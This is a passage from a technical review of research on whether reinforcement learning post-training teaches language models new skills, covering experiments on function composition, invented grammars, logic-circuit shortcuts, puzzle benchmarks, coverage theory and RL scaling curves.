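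Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to problems with three functions by type of mistake. Before the second stage, the model ignored the combination in more than half of the answers, for instance by applying one function and stopping. In most of the rest, it misread the order of the functions. RFT hardly changed this. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and most of its errors were slips in carrying out a single function.

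Its accuracy still fell faster than independent errors alone would explain. If errors were independent, a model that got 64% of pairs right would apply each function correctly 80% of the time and get about 51% of triples right, but this model got 27%. Some functions make the string longer, which may make the later steps harder, but the model probably also hadn't fully learned to follow the nesting.

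On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over its base model grew with more attempts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model caught up. A model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. The lead shrank, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, on single functions and pairs, which the base model could already solve given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new abilities partly because they tested on problems where the base model had little left to learn.

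The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by calculating 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. It solved 35% after reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, with no further practice at Countdown. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised its score only to about 20%, and a model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

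The experiment has a weakness in its first stage, which trained the model on about 116,000 answers that each involved a single function. Llama's pretraining data certainly included a lot of nested code, so the model could probably already interpret $f(g(x))$. The first stage may have trained it to treat each problem as having only one function, and reinforcement learning may then have partly reversed this. That would explain why the model so often applied one function and stopped. The skill would then be less new, although the contrast with RFT would be just as striking.

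Other experiments suggest a model needs some prior experience of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the researchers chained together small problems in modular-style arithmetic, so that each answer fed into the next. If the SFT data included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If the data included only the separate problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. Llama may already have seen plenty of composition in its pretraining, which would reconcile the two findings.

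Training on combinations also helps in ordinary mathematics. The method in *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy was 78% compared with 58%. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the result is better evidence that the skill extends to longer problems than that the skill is new. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing only the separate skills may not be enough for a model to do the combined tasks.

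How hard a solution is to learn depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked which kinds of Countdown solution a model learned during training. It learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones. It remained weak at expressions with the nesting on the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$, perhaps because the model writes from left to right and has to commit to $a$ before it has worked out the rest. Multiplying the success rates of single steps can't account for such differences, since both expressions contain the same three operations.

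### Shortcuts that the pretraining data did not contain

To rule out that a model picked up a skill in pretraining, researchers can write all of the pretraining data themselves. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did this with an invented grammar of 20 letters. Each letter has one to three fixed strings it can expand into. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. The rules also work backwards, so *nd* can contract to *q*. No string belongs to more than one letter, so a program can check every step.

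The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, one rule at a time. They then used GRPO to train it on a new task, which was to reduce a word to the single letter it came from. The word *ndiq*, for instance, reduces to *a* in three steps:

$$ndiq \to qiq \to qs \to a$$

This can be shortened in two ways. A "parallel" contraction applies independent rules at once, as in $ndiq \to qs$. A "macro" contraction skips steps that depend on each other, as in $nds \to a$, which would otherwise go through $qs$. Neither kind appeared in the pretraining data.

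The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the researchers used this limit to set the difficulty. At level 1, a solution made of single steps fits. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on up to level 5. The model therefore needs shortcuts from level 2 onward.

The researchers gave the base model, which had pretraining but no SFT, 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. This puts its average success rate on the two hardest levels below about one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained on nothing harder than level 3.

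Because a program could classify every step, the researchers could watch the new method develop. At first, the model mostly got better at single contractions. Macro contractions started becoming more common around training iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. Most of the macro contractions the model used by the end had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts rather than finding them by chance each time.

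The researchers trained another copy with RFT, using the same kinds of prompt and the same number of rollouts per prompt. This is close to the fairest comparison between reward and imitation. RFT was ahead at first, but it levelled off and reinforcement learning overtook it, with the largest gap on the hardest problems. The model trained with RFT also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the grammar's rules.

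This happened because the reward checked only the format and the final letter. An attempt could include an invalid step and still be rewarded if it ended on the right letter. RFT discards the failures and trains the model to reproduce each success in full, including any invalid steps in it. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ rollouts for a prompt succeed, and that some kind of step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the rollouts that contain the step gives

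$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The bracket is negative when the step is more common among failures than successes. If two of eight rollouts succeed, and an invalid step occurs in one of the two successes and five of the six failures, the bracket is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{5}{6}$, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT trains the model to imitate only the successes, half of which contain the step.

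The two methods differ this much because developers train repeatedly on small samples. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, both would initially push the model in the same direction.

Pretraining still mattered a lot. When the researchers made contractions rarer in the pretraining data, the model never reliably learned shortcuts. Raising the number of contractions again, but with fewer of them in a row, didn't help much. The model apparently had to see sequences of contractions before it could learn to compress them.

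The grammar experiment is strong evidence for composition because nobody can trace the shortcuts to an example in the training text. But the base model must occasionally have written a valid shortcut, perhaps by mistake, or reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward. The hard levels are hard only because of the token limit, and a model that used only single steps could solve them if it were allowed more tokens. The model therefore learned a shorter way to do something that was already possible in principle, though the shorter way is still a different method.

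### The same experiment with a language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, using logical circuits as the task. A circuit combines true-or-false inputs through a series of gates, and the model had to simplify it. The researchers replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary tokens so that the model couldn't easily fall back on what it had read about logic. They used SFT to teach it what each token meant and how to remove one gate at a time, then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

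Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that it could finish one gate at a time, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels. The researchers counted a solution only if every step was valid, and no correct answer relied on an invalid step.

None of the shortcuts the model had learned appeared in the SFT data. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means that exactly one of two things is true, so $Y \oplus Y$ is always false.

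| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning? | Circuits where the model used it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \land (Y \oplus \lnot Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \lor (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \land Y) \lor X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorised the shortcuts as strings. It also used the third shortcut, which its training had never required. But that shortcut closely resembles the first two, since all three remove a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. The fourth works for a different reason, and the model never used it. Because the fourth is a standard law in logic textbooks, the model's failure to use it is some evidence that it wasn't simply recovering what it had read in pretraining. It also suggests that the model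 learned one useful trick rather than a general ability to find shortcuts.

### Starting with no successes

In the grammar, the model could earn its first rewards on easy problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without easy problems to start from. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen a solution in that form.

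In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours and reject all others. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for fully correct programs made no progress, as expected if every rollout fails.

The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. Its programs improved for about 100 steps, but almost none passed every test. At that point, they switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to almost 100%. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for when neural networks abruptly learn a pattern after a long period without visible progress.

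The jump is less mysterious than it looks. Training used 48 puzzles per step with 16 rollouts each, or about 346,000 rollouts over the 450 steps. Even if only one in 10,000 had succeeded, the model would have had about 35 successes to learn from. A success rate that doubles at regular intervals also looks flat for a long time before it rises sharply. So the second phase may well have been ordinary sharpening of very rare successes, with the partial rewards crucial because they made those successes possible.

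The model's failure in 128 attempts at each puzzle is only weak evidence that the ability was new. The failure of ordinary GRPO is better evidence, because the model made many more attempts during that run and still had too few successes to learn from. In practice, the model could not learn the ability until the researchers changed the reward.

The method doesn't always work. In a harder family of puzzles, the partial reward rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Practising first on puzzles about matching colour patterns could replace the partial reward in preparing the model for the sequence puzzles, but practising on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers could not. We would expect this if the model builds its new skill from particular skills it has already learned.

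### Problems that need a different method

Sun had already worked with another team on *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that separates three ways of going beyond the training problems. A model can apply a known method to harder problems, combine methods it learned separately, or find a different kind of method when the familiar one fails. The distinction comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

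A pair of algebra problems makes the last of these clearer. In training, the model solves cubic equations by listing the possible fractional solutions and trying them out. In the test, it gets

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

which has no fractional solution to find. The trick is to substitute $x = t - 2/t$. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic equation in $t^5$. Practice at testing fractions gives no hint of this.

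The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, on about 1,000 problems per experiment. Among problems that differed from the training set, training helped most with harder versions of familiar ones. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The model usually failed problems that required combining two methods it had practised separately, even though it was good at both. On problems that needed a different kind of method, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases, and training lowered it in one case where the base model had done unusually well.

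Yuan and colleagues argue that models failed to combine methods because the training never rewarded combining anything. This fits their finding that training on single functions wasn't enough. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also trained only on single operations, and their models got better at chains of up to five.

DELTA contains another counterexample. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, with separate problems on features such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems with some combinations of features it had never seen together, compared with almost none before training. The researchers suggest that combining features in a program is easier because it mostly means putting pieces of code side by side, whereas the mathematical problems require a new line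 of reasoning. It may also help that language models have seen many examples of how to extend a program or evaluate a long expression. If a model already knows how to combine the skills, improving each skill may be enough, but otherwise it needs to practise combining them.

Even in programming, the model failed when it needed a different idea. In some test problems, special starting conditions make the ball repeat its path exactly, and success on these stayed near zero. Both benchmarks used fairly small models and short training runs, so their results don't show what larger models or longer runs could do. But models failed this way in both mathematics and programming, and the circuit experiment had a similar result: the model extended its shortcut to a similar case but not to a different one.

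### Changes inside the network

If reinforcement learning builds new procedures, one might expect to find new mechanisms inside the model. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for changes in attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. They estimated which heads contributed to a model's answers at different points in training, and called a head "emergent" if it contributed in the trained model but not in the base model.

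Researchers compared SFT and GRPO on the same maths problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had no previous SFT. SFT activated many new attention heads, most of which stayed active until the end. GRPO activated only a few at a time and later dropped many of them, and the number rose and fell with the reward. The researchers conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of the model's existing pathways rather than building new ones, which supports the sceptics.

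However, composition should also produce roughly this result. A model that learns to use its existing skills in a new order may need very few new components, just as a cook can make a new dish without buying equipment. Counting heads can show that the parts are old, which both sides accept, but not whether the model has learned a new procedure for using them.

The evidence that these heads matter for reasoning is also mixed. When the researchers switched off the emergent heads in a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Doing the same in the 7-billion-weight version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. For GRPO, they tested the heads by strengthening or weakening them in the base model, which raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others.

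### Is a recombination new?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results and still say that the models gained no entirely new abilities. The string functions came from fine-tuning, the grammar rules came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning only taught the models to combine them. The models failed in the experiments where combining familiar parts wasn't enough.

Those who count recombined skills as new usually argue that people also learn mostly by recombination. Yuan and colleagues cite the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 account, in which people acquire new skills by combining old ones and practising the combination until it becomes automatic. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their macro contractions to the familiar groups of pieces that expert chess players recognise at a glance, and to the lemmas that save mathematicians from repeating a long derivation. Someone who learns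 to drive already knows how to steer, press a pedal and look in a mirror, but driving still counts as a new skill.

This answer is persuasive against anyone who demands wholly new parts, because hardly any human skill would pass that test. But it could also be too permissive. Every text a model writes is a new arrangement of old tokens, so if any recombination counted as a new skill, models would gain one with every answer. A better criterion is whether the model can use the combination in cases it hasn't practised. The string model met this criterion when it nested functions it had never combined before, and so did the circuit model when it used a shortcut that training hadn't required. Wang and colleagues provide weaker evidence of this kind, because their models may already have been able to chain operations and only needed to make fewer mistakes.

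People sometimes drop a familiar method for a completely different one, and the models in these experiments almost never did. This is the one good point the sceptic can take from comparing models with people, but how much it counts against the models depends on which people we choose. Most people who have only learned to solve cubics by testing fractions wouldn't think of substituting $t - 2/t$ either.

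## The case that the answer depends on the starting model

Experiments on composition have had mixed results. Reinforcement learning taught one model to nest functions and another to take shortcuts through circuits, but in other experiments it didn't help models that could already do every part of a task. Qu argues that these results conflict only if we expect reinforcement learning to affect every model alike. On her account, identical training can make one model more reliable, teach another a new combination of skills, and leave a third unchanged. To predict which will happen, researchers have to measure what the model can do on the task before training.

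### Whole solutions and separate parts

Qu proposes two measurements. "Full-solution support" is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, which researchers can estimate with pass@k at the largest number of attempts they can run. "Primitive coverage" is how well the model carries out each step when the prompt names the step and supplies the correct intermediate result. Qu scores primitive coverage by the weakest step, because one step the model can't do may block the whole solution. A model that does four steps perfectly and the fifth 10% of the time scores 10%.

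If a model scores well on both the separate steps and whole problems, Qu expects amplification, meaning that accuracy on a single attempt rises a lot while pass@k at large k hardly changes. A model that can do every step but almost never completes a solution is "composition-limited". Training may teach it to combine the steps, in which case pass@k should rise at large k too. But if training produces no successes to reward, the developer has to supply worked examples of combining the steps, easier problems or partial rewards. A model that can't do some of the steps is "acquisition-limited" and needs to learn them from examples first. If a model solves whole problems but fails the separate steps, Qu suspects a measurement problem, because the model may have memorised the answers or may be using different steps from the ones tested.

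Qu tested the scheme on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, and a program checked every intermediate string. She used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train several versions of three small models on different material, then applied the same GRPO training to all of them. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

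| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
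| Both, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models that had practised both operations separately did each one almost perfectly, but none of them solved any new problem in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from reinforcement learning. This contrasts with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model probably already nested functions correctly now and then.

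Qu found in the training logs why Gemma's improvement looks like an exception. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, her test of 9,600 attempts would produce no successes about 64% of the time.

Full-solution support clearly matters, but that is nearly true by definition for GRPO, which makes no update when every rollout for a prompt fails. The evidence for primitive coverage is weaker. The models that had practised rotation and then 300 combinations got almost every isolated addition wrong, so by Qu's measure they lacked a necessary step. Reinforcement learning still raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%, presumably because they had learned addition only as part of longer problems. Qu concedes she hasn't shown that primitive coverage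 predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't. Knowing both operations did help the models learn from 100 combinations, but that benefit was already visible in their full-solution support before reinforcement learning began.

### What it costs to find a rare answer

Researchers have tried to put a number on how much a poor starting model costs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the base model's distribution $p_0$ with $q^*$, the ideal result of training under a penalty of strength $\beta$. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal model makes any answer more likely:

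$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{q^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. If the ideal model writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm which can only sample from the model needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

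$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The only way around this is to pay for rewards on a sizeable share of all possible answers. The proof imagines a single good answer hidden among a huge number of bad ones. The learner can keep drawing from the base model until the good answer appears. Alternatively, it can guess settings of the model's weights that would make the answer likely, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of adjustable weights.

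The limit applies to how many answers the learner must generate, not how many it must have checked. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that generates many answers but asks for a reward only when a pair of answers differs in a way that earlier pairs didn't. It therefore needs only a modest number of rewards, however poor the starting model's coverage is. This would help a lot if each check required a laboratory test, but the learner would still have to generate just as many answers to find a one-in-a-billion one.

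The theorem covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of an answer, somewhat like training only the last layer of a network. Its worst case involves only one prompt, so the theorem doesn't rule out that practice on easy problems helps with hard ones.

Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, a learner needs less computation if it can return to intermediate points of an answer and explore from there. The amount then depends on the base model's coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. In the earlier example, the base model gets each of 200 steps right one time in ten, so sampling complete answers would almost never produce a correct solution. A learner that could explore one step at a time would have a manageable problem, because each correct step is only ten times rarer than it should be.

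Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how pretraining produces coverage in the first place. They use a measure that depends on the number of attempts $N$. For a source of good answers $\pi$ and a trained model $\hat\pi$, it is

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of good answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the source is, so a low value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work, a method that draws $N$ answers and keeps the best one. They don't prove this for GRPO, and say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary for it.

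Pretraining minimises average prediction error, which can be low even when a model almost never produces some good answers. Suppose model A makes every good answer 50 times too rare, while model B gives 90% of good answers exactly the right probability but makes the other 10% ten billion times too rare. Model B has the lower average error, because the average logarithm of the ratio is 2.3 for B and 3.9 for A. But if a good answer counts as missed when it is more than $N = 100$ times too rare, A misses none and B misses a tenth. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that models' coverage of good answers sometimes got worse while their average error kept falling. The checkpoint with the lowest error may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

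### Giving the model the current board

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, use the theorem by Foster and colleagues to explain why reinforcement learning so often fails to take language models beyond what the base model could already reach. In their account, an algorithm either relies on a base model that already covers the best answer or resorts to brute-force search, which requires computation that grows as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. These options are not quite separate, because training under the penalty can never make an answer more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times likelier, so that number also caps the computation needed when relying on the base model's coverage. With a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it is the familiar factor of about 22,000. The computation required grows sharply when developers weaken the penalty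 so that a model can move far from a base that almost never succeeds.

Yuan and Xie blame the way language models represent a problem. A chess player needs only the current position, but a language model usually works from the starting position and a growing list of moves. Many lists lead to the same position, but the model has to learn separately what to do after each one. Yuan and Xie propose replacing this history with a "Markov state", a description of the current situation that contains everything relevant to the next decision.

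A combination lock with ten positions and two buttons illustrates this. The correct button moves the lock forward and the wrong one resets it. A small network given the lock's position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. One given only its own earlier button presses had not learned it after 800,000.

The main experiment used Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs). After a short round of SFT, Yuan and Xie used GRPO to train separate models for each puzzle, rewarding only complete solutions. At test time, another model updated the board after every move. The table shows pass@128 before and after reinforcement learning.

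| Puzzle | Model | Sees starting board and past moves | Sees current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Qwen3-4B | 98% → 97% | 100% → 98% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 22% → 4% | 28% → 81% |
| Futoshiki | Qwen3-4B | 5% → 7% | 11% → 85% |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 23% → 0% | 99% → 94% |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | 37% → 1% | 14% → 93% |
| Futoshiki | Qwen2.5-3B | 94% → 84% | 98% → 96% |

With the current board, pass@128 rose enormously in the three cases where the starting model had solved fewer than a third of the puzzles, and fell slightly where it had already solved nearly all of them. The same algorithm and reward therefore produced both of the patterns that researchers argue about, depending on the starting model.

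The gain is real, but the models that saw only past moves had to track the board without seeing it or writing it down. Yuan and Xie did not let any model reason before moving, because a model that reasons tends to work out the board for itself. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on Futoshiki was 0.1% when it saw only past moves, 44% when it saw the current board along with the full history, and 75% when it saw only the current board. Much of the benefit therefore came from not having to reconstruct the board, which an ordinary reasoning model can do in writing. The experiment doesn't show how much replacing the history with the current board would help such a model. Replacing the history is also harder outside puzzles, since somebody has to decide how to describe the current state of, for example, a half-finished proof.

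### Habits, and when reinforcement learning begins

A model's starting state includes general habits as well as skill at particular tasks. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied four such habits in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025): checking a result, giving up on an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired result. Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same reinforcement learning. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits let such models improve substantially. According to Qu's summary, continued pretraining on text rich in the habits also let a model that had stopped improving continue to improve.

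Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits are a cause of the improvement. Adding the habits changed the outcome, which is much better evidence than a correlation would be. The conclusion also makes sense in terms of coverage, because a model that notices a mistake and goes back will sometimes succeed on an attempt that would otherwise have failed, giving training more successes to reinforce. The researchers expect other tasks to favour habits other than these four.

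A developer can also change the starting state by beginning reinforcement learning earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints from that run. At the checkpoint taken after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model had seen no worked solutions in post-training.

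Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When it followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell. Bansal and colleagues conclude that others saw sharpening because they did SFT first, which narrows what the model explores.

That conclusion goes too far. Yue and colleagues saw the base model overtake its trained version in mathematics even though their base models had gone through no SFT. Those models may, however, have seen plenty of worked solutions in pretraining, which could have had a similar effect. The 32 attempts are also too few to distinguish a wider reach from ordinary sharpening in a weak model, just as 16 were too few in the tests of KARL.

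Starting early was also less reliable. When reinforcement learning began after 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported results leave those runs out. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on MATH, a set of competition problems, but adding 10 billion tokens of pretraining text rich in mathematics and reasoning greatly increased the gain. Making the model four times as large raised its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning but hardly changed the gain. Sampling more attempts at each problem during training didn't change the final result either. The content of the pretraining text therefore mattered more than the size of the model or the number of attempts, as one would expect if reinforcement learning depends on skills it can't easily supply itself.

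### Partial credit for rare behaviour

All this assumes that an attempt either succeeds or earns no reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue that the apparent limits of reinforcement learning come largely from such all-or-nothing rewards. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and varied how likely each model was to produce it before training.

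When only the full quotation earned a reward, the outcome depended on how often the model produced it before training. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training, and never did afterwards. The researchers then gave Qwen3-1.7B partial credit, with more for answers that needed fewer letter changes to match the quotation, and it reached nearly 50%.

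They repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side of the equation factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A second model graded the attempts, giving partial credit for reaching any of five parts of the solution. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had supervised fine-tuning. It solved the problem 3.9% of the time before this training, 10.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 92.2% after training with partial credit. Some of its solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

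Clay and colleagues present this as teaching behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. But a model with a 3.9% success rate has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts. Partial credit made learning from rare successes far more effective, but it didn't get the model to solve the problem when it had no successes to learn from. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer, its success rate started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit. Its partial score did climb to around 0.6, so it was relearning some of the intermediate steps. The researchers also trained and tested on the same single problem, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned anything it could use on other problems.

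Sun and colleagues' results on factory puzzles are stronger evidence for the same idea, because their model had failed every attempt before it trained with partial credit. Partial credit lets a model approach a solution in small steps, each likely enough for the model to sample. But someone has to know what counts as getting closer, which may be the hardest part of an unsolved problem.

Clay and colleagues also tested random rewards, using 100 mathematics problems, and found that the effect depended on the starting model. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as Shao and colleagues had found, but a version of OLMo 3 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning fell from 86% to about 32% accuracy on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that practising a few problems strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write, so random rewards help only a model that already strongly favours correct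 answers. This doesn't fully explain the result, since OLMo 3 was right 86% of the time before the training.

### What the ceiling of a training curve means

If the starting model sets a limit, one might hope to read the limit off the training curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that accuracy tends to follow an S-shape as computing power increases: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its writers have since extended, gives the formula as

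$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the point at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a $B$ of 1 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 1,000 hours on one graphics processor, the formula gives an accuracy of 40% after 1,000 hours, 50% after 3,000 and 56% after 9,000.

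The formula separates how quickly a method learns from the ceiling its performance approaches. In a study that used more than 400,000 processor-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A larger model also surpassed one with 8 billion weights while using a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning.

$A$ depends on the training method as well as the base model, so it can't be read as the limit of what the base model contains. If a larger batch raises the ceiling while the base model stays the same, the lower ceiling must have been partly due to the training method. $A$ is also an average over attempts on problems similar to the training problems. Suppose it is 60%, and the base model solves 75% of the same problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. Training could have leveled off without using everything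 the base model could do. It could also have added a few solutions that the base model never finds, and lost others. The curve can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which problems the model solved.

The ceiling is hard to estimate, too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to Qwen3-14B's scores during reinforcement learning. One was S-shaped, with a ceiling, and the other rose without limit, by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in computing power. Both fitted the results well. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so the scores must eventually level off, but the data didn't show where.

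### A chess model built from the first game

The studies so far mostly vary either the starting model or the amount of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both. They used chess, where they could control everything a model had seen and track the probability of every legal move.

Shen and colleagues pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on records of human games from the website Lichess, using up to about 52 billion tokens. They then used SFT to train the models on reasoning written entirely in chess moves. To produce this reasoning, they sampled several continuations of a position from a pretrained model, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the tree branch by branch, followed by the correct solution. Finally, they applied GRPO on chess puzzles.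 The model had to find the single best move at each turn, while the program supplied the opponent's replies. It received a reward of 1 only if every move was right. The researchers removed any pretraining game that included a position from the puzzles.

Most of their runs stopped well before accuracy levelled off, so they couldn't estimate a ceiling reliably. Instead they approximated the rising part of Khatri and colleagues' S-curve by a straight line and asked whether pretraining could predict its height and slope. The result is

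$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

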